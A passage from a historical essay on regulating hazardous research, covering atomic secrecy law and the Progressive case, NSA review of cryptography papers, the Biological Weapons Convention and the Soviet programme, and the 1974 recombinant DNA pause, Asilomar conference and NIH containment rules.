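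The centrifuge, laser fusion and laser enrichment all fell under the Act without amendment, which is good evidence that a legislature can regulate methods it has never heard of. But by 1946 physicists knew that every bomb would need fissionable material, so a rule about all ways of producing it was bound to cover the important discoveries. A legislator in early 1939 could not have relied on this and would have had to restrict most of nuclear physics.

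The people in the table also had reasons to cooperate, such as wanting patents, contracts or the Commission's goodwill. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviets captured in 1945 and put to work designing centrifuges, had none of these reasons. The Soviets released him in 1956, and he took a much better design to the West. Bernstein writes that Iran's centrifuges are modified versions of it. An American law could not make Zippe's knowledge secret. The United States did extend its reach, however, by trading information for control. Tony Benn, the British technology minister, complained in his diary in 1968 that Britain was "absolutely tied hand and foot" and could not pass its nuclear technology to anyone without American permission.

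Wellerstein doubts that any of this had much effect on who got the bomb. He told D'Agostino that countries' successes and failures usually depended on politics, money, treaties and industry, and seldom on information that someone could write down. Shapin quotes him as saying that the United States could drop all the secrecy tomorrow without making the world measurably more dangerous. The best argument he offers for secrecy is that it might make a weapons programme somewhat slower or more expensive, and so give diplomats longer to stop it. He thinks this argument is reasonable but hard to prove. The law's effect is hard to separate from the effect of controls on the material, which everyone agrees mattered.

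### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. The government asked a federal court to block publication, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction.

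The government argued that information from public sources can become secret when someone draws it together and sees what it means. It did not claim that Morland had stolen anything. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same facts, and that a law banning discussion of a whole subject was too broad and too vague to be constitutional. Warren found that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that were not public, and that even where the facts were public, it took skill to recognise which were relevant. He upheld the Act against the charges of vagueness and breadth, but did not expressly rule on whether ideas could be born classified.

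No higher court settled the question. In September a newspaper printed a letter that contained much the same information, written by another amateur researcher, and the government dropped the case. The magazine had spent about $250,000 on lawyers. Quist calls this the only lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. But the Energy Department told Congress in 1980 that it had also obtained a court order against the publisher of a Berkeley student newspaper in the same affair.

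The lawsuit probably gave away more information than it protected. The Commission's usual response to private speculation about weapons was to say nothing, because either censoring or approving an article would confirm that it was accurate. To get an injunction, the government had to abandon that policy. The Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, swore in an affidavit that Morland had the general principles right. Without the lawsuit, a foreign weapons designer who read the article would have had to wonder whether Morland was correct.

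An Energy Department official nevertheless told the House Committee on Government Operations that the Act had worked. Congressman Paul McCloskey pointed out that it had not suppressed the information. He suggested that the department's real power lay in threatening to use the law, since a court test might show that nobody could be convicted under it. The department's lawyer answered that this "may very well be true".

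In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. But they expect American courts to presume that any advance ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

### Cryptography and voluntary review

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wanted similar powers over cryptography when university researchers took up the subject in the 1970s. It feared that the researchers' papers would lead other countries to improve their codes, or would reveal the principles behind American ones. The laws it could use were weaker. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency thought disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security". No court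 ever reviewed whether such an order was justified.

In April 1978 the NSA had the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. The material turned out to have already been published. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error and set up a senior committee to review later ones. When its members disagreed about a device for scrambling radio conversations, he imposed secrecy himself, reasoning that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security.

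These orders applied only to people who sought patents. As Inman acknowledged, Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had only published in a journal. The law therefore most restricted inventors who had told the government what they were doing, and could not stop academics who wanted only to publish.

Inman said publicly that the government had too little power over private work on codes. *Science* magazine reported that he wanted authority like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The House committee found no law that made cryptographic ideas born classified and warned against creating one by regulation or agreement. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, disputed that secrecy would make the country safer. He argued that the United States had the most to lose from weak public codes because it relied on computers more than any other country, and that foreign governments were improving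 their own codes anyway.

The dispute led to a voluntary arrangement. A study group of academics and NSA officials, organised by the American Council on Education, proposed in 1981 that researchers send papers on cryptography to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

The scheme resembled Gregory Breit's 1940 review of fission papers but was weaker. Breit's committee worked through journal editors, while the NSA relied on authors to submit their papers voluntarily. Breit's reviewers were also fellow physicists, and in wartime their colleagues could guess their reasons. The House committee summed up the NSA's usual message to authors as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why", and thought this would exhaust their goodwill. By 1991 anyone could download a strong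 encryption program for free, so the review cannot have delayed public cryptography for very long. Online commerce later came to depend on strong encryption, which suggests that Hellman was right about the harm of suppressing it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, also covers undiscovered methods, but it controls weapons rather than information. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents in war.

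The Biological Weapons Convention uses a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans things by their intended use and not by a list of substances or methods. A laboratory may lawfully keep a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine, but keeping the same bacterium for a weapon breaks the treaty. Because the treaty also refers to quantities, outsiders can argue that a stock far larger than any vaccine programme could use must have some other purpose.

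The Biological Weapons Convention still covers methods invented after it was signed. Biologists published the first experiment that joined DNA from different organisms in October 1972, six months after the signing. If the convention had listed the known diseases, it would not have covered altered organisms, and members would have had to negotiate an amendment for each new technique. Because it has no such list, they only had to confirm, at a review conference in 1986, that it applies to artificially created agents as well as natural ones. By the same reasoning, a weapon made from mirror life would already be illegal. But the convention would not stop a laboratory from making a mirror organism for peaceful reasons, and the scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 were worried about accidents as well as weapons.

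The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons, and separately lists the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. The Soviet nerve agents known as Novichok were not on the lists in 2018, when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, but the convention already banned their use as weapons. Members added them to the lists in 2019, which made them subject to declaration and inspection.

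The Biological Weapons Convention has neither lists nor inspectors, partly for technical reasons. An inspector can count missiles or weigh plutonium, but cannot see what a culture of bacteria is intended for. Vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment. A country can destroy its stocks before a visit and grow new ones afterwards. The treaty also permits defensive research, which can look very similar to preparation for an attack.

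In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) gives a political reason why the treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors. Some powerful countries thought biological weapons less effective than others they had, so it mattered less to them whether everyone complied. Chemical weapons seemed more useful on the battlefield, and the treaty on them does have inspectors. Consistent with this view, President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, while the United States kept its nuclear arsenal. Politics and the difficulty of inspection probably both played a part. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the result, partly because it doubted that the inspections would catch cheats.

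### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and was one of the three governments that formally administered it. It then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme, which also included military and other laboratories, eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Its scientists used the new genetic methods to alter disease agents.

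In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but could not prove it. The Biological Weapons Convention allowed a member to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

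Everything Biopreparat did to prepare weapons was illegal under the convention, including its work with methods that did not exist when diplomats agreed on the text. No gap in the wording allowed this work, and it would have been just as illegal under a treaty with a long list of named diseases. A broad definition determines whether an activity is forbidden, but someone still has to detect the activity.

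The convention may have made the Soviet programme more attractive, because a secret weapon gives a greater advantage when rivals have given theirs up. But Soviet officials seem to have been motivated more by suspicion, as many apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections could have reassured them about the Americans as well as exposing their own programme, although Soviet leaders of the 1970s were very unlikely to have accepted them.

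Trager still thinks the convention is worth having. By his account, Syria is the only country that has recently claimed to possess biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on such weapons could not admit it to colleagues. He concedes that nobody can be very sure what would have happened without the treaty, but he suspects that some leaders would have used biological weapons to shock and intimidate. This is hard to test because most countries never wanted the weapons, and those that did may have given them up as unreliable. But a government that must hide its programme loses the help of foreign scientists and risks exposure by its own, as when Pasechnik revealed the Soviet programme.

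### Banning weapons that nobody has identified

The Biological Weapons Convention covers unknown methods of making a known kind of weapon. Diplomats have also tried to cover kinds of weapon that nobody has thought of. In August 1948 a UN commission on conventional armaments defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. The commission was using the definition to settle which weapons were outside its remit, not to ban them, so the vague wording about future weapons did no harm.

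In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning the development of any new type of weapon of mass destruction. Western governments replied that states can ban only weapons that someone has identified, because otherwise nobody could say what the treaty prohibited or check whether others were obeying it. They preferred to keep new science under review and negotiate a separate agreement for each new weapon once it was identified. In 1977 the Soviet Union conceded part of this argument by offering a revised draft that listed examples, including weapons based on particle beams and on very low-frequency sound.

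The objection about checking was a good one, and the best evidence for it was the Soviet Union itself, which made the proposal in the year the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, while its secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, was growing. The objection about definition was weaker, since the same Western governments had just accepted a treaty that covered agents nobody had identified. It still had some force, because a biologist can recognise a living agent or a toxin without knowing how anyone made it, but people can judge whether a weapon is comparable to an atomic bomb only when they know roughly what it does. By then its development may be well advanced. Western governments probably also wanted to avoid restrictions on their own military research.

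The Western method also has a weakness, because it requires somebody to recognise the weapon early and the major powers to agree quickly. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Both governments knew what they wanted to ban, and neither seemed to want the weapon. But other states raised further issues, such as attacks on nuclear power stations, and the negotiations never produced a treaty.

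### Bans agreed before wide use

States have sometimes banned an identified weapon before it spread. The environmental modification treaty, which they began signing in 1977, forbids hostile manipulation of natural processes if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators had in mind acts such as causing earthquakes, steering hurricanes and changing the climate. Nobody knew how to do most of these, so the treaty also covered undiscovered methods, which it defined by their effects.

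The treaty required its members to give up very little. It bans only hostile use and does not restrict research or peaceful weather modification. The United States had seeded clouds from 1967 to 1972 to make rain over supply routes in Southeast Asia, but the military results were doubtful and the programme had ended before the negotiations began. The treaty's thresholds are also high enough that small operations of this kind might still be legal. No country could have used an earthquake as a weapon, so the fact that none has openly done so since 1977 is not evidence that the treaty works.

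The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers required countries to give up more. It forbids them to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. By then these weapons were close to deployment. A Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the US Army was developing one that a soldier could carry, until the Pentagon cancelled the program that October. Armies had a use for such lasers, and the technology was getting cheaper, so they might well have spread without the ban.

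Even so, governments gave up only a small part of what they could do with lasers. They kept lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling enemy sensors. The protocol does not ban blindness caused incidentally by lawful uses, nor does it ban developing or making blinding lasers. Trager holds that, in general, arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the ...". The laser protocol is a partial exception, since the Pentagon canceled a nearly finished weapon but still had plenty of other ways to disable enemy soldiers.

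## The 1974 pause on selected recombinant DNA experiments

The Biological Weapons Convention did not restrict peaceful research, so it did not prevent biologists from making a dangerous organism by accident. By 1974 some biologists thought this could happen. They could join DNA from different species and have the bacterium *Escherichia coli* copy the result. *E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange DNA with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Nobody knew whether any of the new combinations could spread outside a laboratory or make anyone ill.

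The biologists already had a working method for recombining DNA, whereas the physicists of 1939 had foreseen the harm without knowing how it could be produced. The method had been published, so publicly naming the experiments that worried them revealed little. But the biologists could not show that these were the dangerous ones, and the surest way to find out was to run them.

### The experiment Paul Berg dropped

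Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He and a graduate student, Janet Mertz, planned to join its DNA to bacterial DNA and put the result into *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed that they would put tumour virus genes into a gut bacterium, and telephoned Berg. Berg told *Discover* that he was annoyed at first and had told the caller to go to hell, but then decided that he could not know the experiment was completely safe.

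The little evidence available was reassuring. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, with no apparent change in how many developed cancer. But none of this evidence concerned gut bacteria carrying the virus's genes. Berg consulted other scientists and that autumn postponed putting the DNA into bacteria. Mertz dropped the project too. In 1972 she found a much easier way to join DNA and used it to make the SV40 combination, but destroyed the product without putting it into *E. coli*. She said she had not wanted to create "a monster that killed a million people".

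In January 1973 Berg held a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The experts found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in people. Around the same time Berg had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had been exposed to it. Nobody was ill, and contaminated vaccine might explain some of the exposure, but the results did not show that ordinary laboratory practice kept viruses away from people.

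Berg's laboratory lost priority because it stopped alone. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the suspended experiment gave an opening to Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. In early 1973 they joined DNA from two plasmids, small rings of DNA that many bacteria carry, and *E. coli* copied the result. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to do the same with frog DNA, without telling Berg. Morrow had chosen frog DNA partly because it seemed unlikely to raise safety concerns. Berg was upset about losing priority. The French physicists had feared the same loss in 1939 if they kept quiet.

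### Two letters

Boyer described his work with Cohen in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings in New England. Two younger scientists asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The participants still there the next morning discussed them for about half an hour, then voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and publish the letter.

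Singer and Söll (1973) warned of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature", some of which might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked the Academy to set up a committee that could recommend action if it seemed necessary, but they did not ask anyone to stop work. *Science* printed their letter in September, which brought the subject to many biologists who had never considered it.

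At Singer's suggestion, the Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. By then he knew that dropping his own experiment had not stopped others from pursuing it. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the scientists asking for plasmids planned to do the same thing with tumour viruses. In Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg recalled that callers would describe "some kind of horror experiment" without having thought about the risk at all. On 17 April 1974 he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

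They did so in a letter that appeared in *Science* on 26 July, and also in *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. It had eleven signatories, including Boyer and Cohen. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment, and to think hard before doing another:

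- **Defer:** making plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those strains did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless they already existed in nature.
- **Defer:** joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.
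- **Weigh carefully:** joining DNA from animal cells to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, so a biologist might copy something harmful without meaning to.

They asked the director of the NIH to consider immediately setting up a committee to oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the new molecules, and write guidelines for researchers. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

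The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile experiments altogether. It was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep recombinant DNA molecules from spreading. Scientists could therefore resume the experiments without knowing how dangerous they were, if they could contain the molecules.

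Nearly all of this depended on existing biological knowledge. Doctors already knew the harm that toxins and resistant bacteria could do, so the signatories could pick out experiments likely to produce them. They were less able to deal with surprises. According to Yi, Morrow's frog experiment helped bring about the pause because it suggested that bacteria might copy and use genes from almost any source, yet the signatories left experiments of that kind to each scientist's judgement.

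### Why the pause held

Many scientists protested the letter, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, complained to *Nature* that its authors could have been less pompous. He was annoyed partly because the journal had dropped a word from the letter, so that it seemed to call for a ban on research he had been doing for years.

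Few laboratories were doing this work, and most of them knew one another. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme everyone used to cut DNA, and Cohen had supplied the plasmid. This gave the signatories some control over materials, though not for long, since Berg thought the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". The signatories also had great standing. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky's remark that the list of names "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". James Watson already had a Nobel Prize, and David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans and Berg each won one within about six years.

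The signatories also joined the pause they were asking for. Baltimore, for example, put aside his plans to use the technique on polio virus. Unlike in 1939, the most likely rivals had agreed to stop, so a biologist who complied had less reason to fear that they would get ahead.

Funders also supported the pause. The NIH, which paid for much of the field's research, had set up the committee the signatories requested by October, and Britain's Medical Research Council started its own review. Neither threatened to punish anyone, but scientists who depended on their grants had good reason to comply. The three journals had printed the letter, so anyone who did a deferred experiment would probably have had to justify it when trying to publish the results.

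The limited scope and the promised end probably mattered most. Scientists had to give up only certain experiments, and only for about seven months. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, compares this to racing drivers holding their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, which they accept much more readily than a permanent limit on their engines. Watson signed the letter in July but soon lost patience. By February he wanted the pause to end, and he later called it "a silly emotional response".

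### Evidence of compliance

In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) write that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium. Cook-Deegan says more cautiously that there are no known violations. His wording is better because nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, and Berg and Singer were assessing a moratorium they had campaigned for.

Still, the evidence that scientists complied is fairly good. Some made their compliance public. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop the experiments of the first type he was already doing. Competitors would have had good reason to expose anyone who cheated, and scientists would have earned little credit for experiments they kept secret.

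The breach people mention most often came after the pause, under the NIH rules. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH director had not yet certified. He apparently misunderstood the difference between approval and certification. *Science* did not report the breach until the end of September. A violation in 1974 might also have stayed hidden for months, but it is less likely to have stayed hidden for fifty years, because historians and patent lawyers have gone through the records so closely. Another supposed breach, at Harvard, turned out to be a paperwork problem.

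Biologists did not always keep such promises. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson, who wanted the viruses for Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to share them. The NIH eventually required recipients to sign an agreement, but Fredrickson reports that a number of them did not comply. Those promises were private and had no end date, which may be why scientists kept them less well than they observed the 1974 pause.

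None of this covers secret military laboratories. Soviet officials were building up their biological weapons programme at the time, and nobody outside it could have known whether its scientists had paused any experiments.

### Stanford's patent application

While other scientists were pausing selected experiments, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's licensing, had read about the frog experiment in *The New York Times*. Cohen was reluctant at first, but Reimers persuaded him, and he submitted a formal description of the invention on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter appeared. Stanford filed the application in November because the legal deadline was close.

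Stanford's patent application did not break the pause, since the signatories had asked people to defer experiments and had not mentioned patents. But in February 1975 Reimers told a Stanford administrator that biochemists there were worried about how other scientists would see a university that filed for a patent while telling everyone else to "go slow". Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims to the invention. Morrow insisted that the patent must not restrain other scientists from doing such research.

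Berg knew about the patent application while he was organising the conference that would decide whether to end the pause. Yi cites the historian Matthew Cobb's view that Berg feared publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most participants seem not to have known. When Helling asked Cohen about it at the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it. If all the participants had known, some might have trusted the organisers less, even though Stanford's lawyer said that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally.

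Stanford argued that it could use the patent to make the technology safer, and Cohen later said the university would require companies to follow the NIH rules as a condition of their licences. This was reasonable because the NIH could impose its rules only on people it funded, whereas every company that wanted to copy genes in bacteria would need the patented technique, at least until someone found another. But Reimers had conceded in August 1974 that the main safeguard was the conduct of scientists. Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively controlled the technology during the commercial race that followed.

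### The Asilomar conference

Before the Asilomar conference, Berg looked for precedents. He read Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about uranium and the 1967 treaty that bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but found no guidance on how to proceed. About 150 people attended the conference from 24 to 27 February 1975, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Nearly all were molecular biologists, and Berg had made the final choice of participants. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended.

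Three working groups were supposed to study the risks in advance. The group on plasmids produced a long and cautious report. The group on animal viruses had misunderstood the schedule and wrote its two-page report after arriving. Most of its members thought that existing rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk were sufficient for the great majority of experiments. Lewis dissented because he wanted scientists to wait until safer organisms were available to carry the DNA. A day later the group issued a new report, signed by all its members, which endorsed using safer organisms as well as secure laboratories.

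When the plasmid group presented its report, Anderson asked which of its members had ever handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted that they had too little experience. Watson called for an end to the pause without the detailed restrictions the group wanted, and Singer asked him what had changed in the previous six months. Very little had changed. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but nobody had tested the feared combinations themselves.

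The conference made more progress on containment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on using bacteria and viruses weakened so they could not survive outside the laboratory. Some participants worked late that night and had a design on paper by morning. If such organisms worked, scientists could meet the second condition for ending the pause without first settling how dangerous the experiments were.

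On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke and, Berg recalled, "put the fear of God into the audience". Alexander Capron told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because this was a decision for society. Roger Dworkin explained how courts might hold them liable for an accident, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over their research.

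Before the session, scientists might have supposed that if they failed to agree, they could go home and decide for themselves. Now they expected lawsuits and government rules, and Fredrickson writes that they became determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. Some participants may have voted for restrictions mainly to avoid worse ones, so the agreement that followed is imperfect evidence of how dangerous they thought the research was.

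The final session began at 8:30 the next morning and had to end by noon. Berg wanted to avoid a series of votes, but Brenner proposed testing opinion on a statement that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". Nearly everyone agreed. They then argued about the details until the lunch bell rang. Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole document as a provisional statement. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter that began the pause. Cohen said he could not support a statement whose wording he had not seen.

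*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended replacing the pause with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The NIH committee adopted them as interim rules almost immediately. Scientists could now work with DNA from animal viruses under these precautions, but were still to defer some experiments, including those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. For one large group of experiments, restrictions became tighter when the pause ended. In July 1974 the signatories had asked scientists only to think carefully before copying animal genes. After Asilomar, scientists copying unidentified pieces of mammalian DNA were supposed to use weakened organisms that were still being developed.

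### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but did not. Signer belonged to an offshoot of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. During the conference, members of Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely alone, and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Krimsky later complained that the participants had considered only the experiments they wanted to do themselves and ignored what companies and others might do with the technique.

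Berg and Singer replied in 1995 that leaving out ethics and law had been "deliberate". They wrote that there was too little time, and that it was premature to discuss speculative applications that were not imminent when the urgent question was public safety. Their answer is good for human genetic engineering, which nobody was close to attempting in 1975. The narrow agenda probably also made agreement possible, because the participants could barely agree on laboratory precautions in three and a half days, and Signer's question was whether anyone should do this work at all.

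That answer is weaker for commerce, because Stanford had filed its patent application three months earlier and Berg knew it. Military uses were not remote either, given what Soviet scientists were starting to do, though a meeting of biologists in California could hardly have stopped them. One of the working groups warned about weapons and recommended a treaty to ban them. The Biological Weapons Convention already covered such weapons and came into force a month after the conference.

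The public, left out at first, became involved in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build and voted for a three-month moratorium of its own. The council appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who heard more than 100 hours of testimony. According to Distillations, the city then followed the board's advice and passed a law that largely adopted the NIH rules. Many scientists had feared that laypeople would shut the research down, but the board reached much the same conclusion as the experts.

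## Safety rules set by estimated risk, and how they were relaxed

The committee that the Berg letter had asked the NIH to set up first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended, and took most of 1975 to turn the conference's provisional statement into detailed rules. Most of the critics who wrote in about its July draft thought it too lax. In December the members compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item. Donald Fredrickson, who had just become director of the NIH, later called this "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure" in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He disappointed the committee's chairman by insisting on a public hearing before he would issue any rules.

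He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced and promised to send them to about 25,000 grantees and contractors.

### How the classes worked

As far as anyone knew, nobody had ever made a hazardous organism with recombinant DNA, so there was no accident record to rank experiments by. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft statement on environmental effects, explains that the agency instead ranked them by what biologists knew about the ingredients. It rated an experiment more dangerous if the DNA came from a harmful organism, if the scientist was copying an unsorted mixture of genes rather than purified, harmless genes, or if bacteria carrying the DNA could survive outside the laboratory and pass it on. Primate DNA got a higher rating than DNA from simpler organisms because it is more like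 human DNA and so more likely to combine with it. The NIH generally assumed that a combination was more dangerous than its most dangerous ingredient.

Each class required a matching level of containment, or barriers that keep experimental organisms from escaping or from surviving outside the laboratory. The four physical levels closely resembled those American laboratories already used for known infectious agents. They ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory with open benches, to P4, an isolated area where scientists handled organisms through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets.

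The rules also set three levels of biological containment, all using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. The second level required bacteria weakened so that no more than one in 100 million could maintain the copied DNA outside the laboratory.

The two kinds of barrier were meant to back each other up. The NIH estimated that good safety cabinets could cut a worker's exposure by a factor of 10,000. If one bacterium in 10,000 got past the cabinet, and one in 100 million of those could survive, only one in a trillion would do both. But a scientist who drops a flask outside the cabinet has only the weakened bacteria to rely on. The lawyer Peter Barton Hutt objected, in comments recorded in *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that physical barriers depended too much on fallible people. He wanted protection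 to rest on weakened organisms wherever there was any risk.

The NIH prohibited the experiments with toxin genes and highly dangerous microbes that the Asilomar statement had told scientists to keep deferring. It also prohibited a few others, such as releasing altered organisms into the environment and making microbes resistant to useful drugs if they did not acquire that resistance in nature. Drug resistance was a special worry because it could help the bacteria spread in a patient taking the drug. By contrast, most foreign genes are a burden to the bacteria that carry them, and the NIH calculated that a strain growing 10% more slowly than its natural rivals would fall from 90% of a population to one in a million in little more than a week.

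The committee's policy was to start with high containment and lower it only on good evidence that the risk was smaller than people had thought. The philosopher Daniel Callahan supported this policy. He argued that scientists have no moral duty to do such research but do have a duty not to cause harm, so the "worriers" should get the benefit of the doubt.

The biologist Robert Sinsheimer wanted scientists to replace *E. coli* with a microbe that does not live in people or animals. He pointed out that people could stop making the pesticide DDT but could not recall an organism that had escaped and was multiplying. Paul Berg replied that *E. coli* was the best understood candidate, and that a new microbe would raise the same unanswered questions about risk. Berg won the argument, and this later made the rules much easier to relax, because most laboratories used the K-12 strain of *E. coli* and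 evidence about that one strain could settle most cases.

### Testing the feared experiments

Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, suggested that the NIH run the most worrying experiments itself, in its most secure laboratories, to get evidence that would calm the debate. Wallace Rowe, an NIH virologist who thought the risks were real, took up the suggestion with his colleague Malcolm Martin. They put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into weakened K-12 and tested whether the bacteria could infect mice. The virus infects mice so easily that even a small amount should have been detectable.

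In May 1977 opponents sued to block the study, and a federal court ruled against them in March 1978. Their objection was reasonable, since the only direct way to find out whether such an experiment was dangerous was to do it. But without the study, the NIH would have had to rely on expert opinion alone.

The results, published in 1979, were largely reassuring. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice after researchers extracted it from the bacteria, but far less readily than the virus itself. This was good evidence about one kind of virus in one weakened strain of bacteria, but it showed much less about toxin genes, which could do harm without infecting anyone.

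The other assessments were meetings of experts:

- In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, reports a consensus that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.
- In January 1978 American and European virologists considered whether copying a virus's DNA in K-12 was more dangerous than handling the virus. They concluded that it was no more dangerous and usually less.
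- Another workshop that year examined experiments with agricultural pathogens, and the NIH changed its draft rules in response to this and the virus meeting.

Fredrickson describes the case for K-12 more cautiously than Talbot does. He writes that the strain probably could not become an *epidemic* pathogen. Talbot's claim is considerably stronger, because a bacterium might make one laboratory worker ill and never cause an epidemic. Both men were NIH officials defending a decision to relax the rules, so the weaker claim is safer to accept.

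Some of the evidence for relaxing the rules was also older than the rules themselves. The summary of early 1976 cited studies in which people and calves had swallowed very large numbers of K-12 bacteria, which usually failed to colonise them. It warned against generalising, since antibiotics or an unusual mix of gut bacteria might change the result. Experts on infection could have told the NIH in 1975 some of what it learned in 1977. Fredrickson later thought that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted such experts much earlier, and Ephraim Anderson had made much the same complaint at Asilomar.

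### Thirty months without a revision

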